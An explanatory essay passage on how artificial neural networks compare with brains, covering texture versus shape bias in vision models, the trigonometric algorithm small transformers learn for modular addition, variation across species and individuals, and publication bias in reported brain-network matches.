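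How well networks predict IT responses also depends on timing. In *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026), monkeys watched short videos, and networks designed for still images predicted the early part of the response (about 90 to 180 milliseconds) much better than the later part (480 to 570 milliseconds). Networks trained on video better predicted the later responses of some neurons.

### Texture and shape

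A well-known difference between human and artificial vision is how much each relies on shape rather than texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They had people and networks sort the images into 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. The table combines their results with those of two later studies that used the same kind of test.

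| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| AlexNet | 43% |
| InceptionV1 | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, trained on repainted photographs | 81% |
| Vision-language models (2024) | 53–74% |
| ResNet-50, trained on simulated infant vision (2025) | 90% |

InceptionV1 has curve detectors, as the visual cortex does, yet it mostly follows texture when shape and texture conflict. A match in what units detect therefore does not guarantee a match in how the whole system reaches its answer.

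Networks can classify many ImageNet photographs correctly without using overall shape. A network restricted to patches nine pixels wide had the right answer among its top five guesses 70% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Training on these images raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%.

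Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test exaggerates the difference, because the texture also filled the background and people answered by clicking on icons that showed shapes. They removed one cue at a time instead. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% after the shuffling, and a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%. By this test, the older network depended on local shape more than people did, and better training removed much of the difference.

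Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that a ratio does not measure how well a network uses either cue. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same 80% shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, rely on shape more than older classifiers did. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found that most of them followed shape more often than texture, and that the wording of the question could shift that balance somewhat. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained the networks that came closest to people by imitating how eyesight develops. Training began with blurred, faint and washed-out pictures that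 gradually became clearer. The change in contrast had the largest effect, and the benefit shrank when the stages came in random order.

Newer models still differ from people on other cues. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested current open-weight models on seven other conflicts between cues. When one object supplied the coarse structure of an image and another the fine detail, people named the coarse one 80% of the time, while four of the models did so 42% to 60% of the time. When a misleading word covered an object, people named the object 68% of the time, while the models ranged from 29% to 97%. The models differ so much from one another that they have no single way of seeing to compare with the human one.

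Texture bias therefore seems to depend on how a network was trained. Correcting it still leaves other differences. Feather and colleagues found that training networks on repainted photographs did not make their metamers any more recognizable.

### Addition by rotation

Small networks trained on modular addition can learn a well-understood mechanism that has no known counterpart in a brain. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They found that it turned each number into an angle and added the angles with trigonometry.

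A twelve-hour clock shows how this works. Five hours after nine o'clock, it is two o'clock. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 270° and −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

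These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle that represents two o'clock. The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(60° − 30°c). The score is 1 for two o'clock, 0.87 for one and three o'clock, and −1 for eight o'clock.

The right answer scores only slightly higher than the next-best answers, so the network repeats the calculation with angles of other sizes and adds up the scores. If each hour also counts as 150°, the combined score is 2 for two o'clock and 0 for one and three o'clock. The next-highest score is now 1, for noon and four o'clock. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five angle sizes.

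All the evidence for this account comes from the network itself. Its weights and activations repeat at regular intervals, as sines and cosines do. Of the 512 neurons in its middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, the network's accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the error, while removing everything else from the output reduced the error by 70%. Finding the same algorithm in a brain would add almost nothing to this evidence.

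The closest known biological parallel is a fruit fly circuit described in *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain*. The circuit works out which way the fly is moving through the world by adding vectors, combining the direction the fly is facing with its direction of travel relative to its body. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* suggests that wave-shaped patterns of activity suit such calculations, because adding two waves of the same frequency gives another wave of that frequency. The fly also combines angles on a circle, but there is no evidence that it adds numbers or checks the result at several angle sizes.

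Trigonometric addition recurs in some artificial networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in a network that generates pictures of the answers. But the task does not require this method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites work on networks without attention that add in other ways.

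Researchers have also corrected a mistaken description of a related network without comparing it with a brain. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that they only appeared to do so because they had been analyzed with a mathematical tool designed for addition. Analysis with a tool suited to multiplication shows that the network converts multiplication into addition by working with exponents. For example, in remainders after division by 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁵, which leaves 5.

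### Which brain?

Brains differ from one another too, so a network feature may have a counterpart in one species but not another. High-low frequency detectors have a partial counterpart in mouse V1, but nobody has reported one in primate V1. The best way to model a brain area also varies. Linsley and colleagues note that training a network to recognize objects first has helped researchers predict how neurons respond in primates, while networks trained directly on recordings have been enough to model the early visual cortex of mice.

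The networks that best match the brain can differ even between two primate species. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) compares networks with human brain scans and with electrode recordings from macaques, and finds that the networks rank differently for the two species in higher visual areas. Some of this disagreement may come from the different recording methods.

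Individuals of one species can also solve a task in different ways. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes variation in the computations behind decisions where the right response depends on context. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* cites similar evidence that rats that did about equally well at such a task used different strategies, and notes that most studies treat these differences as noise and average them out. If half the rats use one method and half another, the average may not describe any of them, and a network that closely matched one rat would look like a poor model of the brain when compared with that average.

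A fairer standard is how well one animal matches another. Networks agreed with monkeys less than monkeys agreed with each other on the image-sorting measure, so individual variation alone does not explain the difference between networks and monkeys.

### Counting the mismatches

Researchers have more reason to write about a unit that resembles a famous neuron than about one that resembles no known neuron, and it is unclear how many failed comparisons go unpublished. This could greatly distort the published record. Suppose 20 of a network's 100 features have counterparts in a brain, and researchers publish 15 of these matches but only 2 of the 80 mismatches. A reader who counts the published cases would conclude that 88% of the features have counterparts, rather than 20%.

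Readers can also overlook mismatches in a paper that reports a match. The grid-cell models that lacked several modules became known for their hexagons. Similarly, the line-length mechanism's likeness to place cells is easier to remember than the parts of it found only in language models. Feather and colleagues describe a related problem with pictures of what networks respond to. Researchers often bias these pictures toward looking natural, which can hide how strange the network's responses are, and few have measured whether people recognize the results.

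To make a fair tally, researchers would have to fix the criterion for a match in advance, choose features without knowing whether a brain has them, and separate features that biologists have looked for and not found from those nobody has looked for. Repeating the comparison across several training runs and several animals would show how much each kind of system varies.

Researchers should compare brains and networks in both directions. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) tests how well a network predicts IT and how well IT predicts the network. A network with units for curves and for fur can predict a neuron that responds only to curves, but that neuron cannot predict the fur unit. Researchers who test only how well the network predicts the brain area will miss every feature that the network has and the brain area lacks.

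The survey of neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 would be a practical place to start. Researchers could draw 100 of its neurons at random, write down a description and a test for each, and publish all 100 results.
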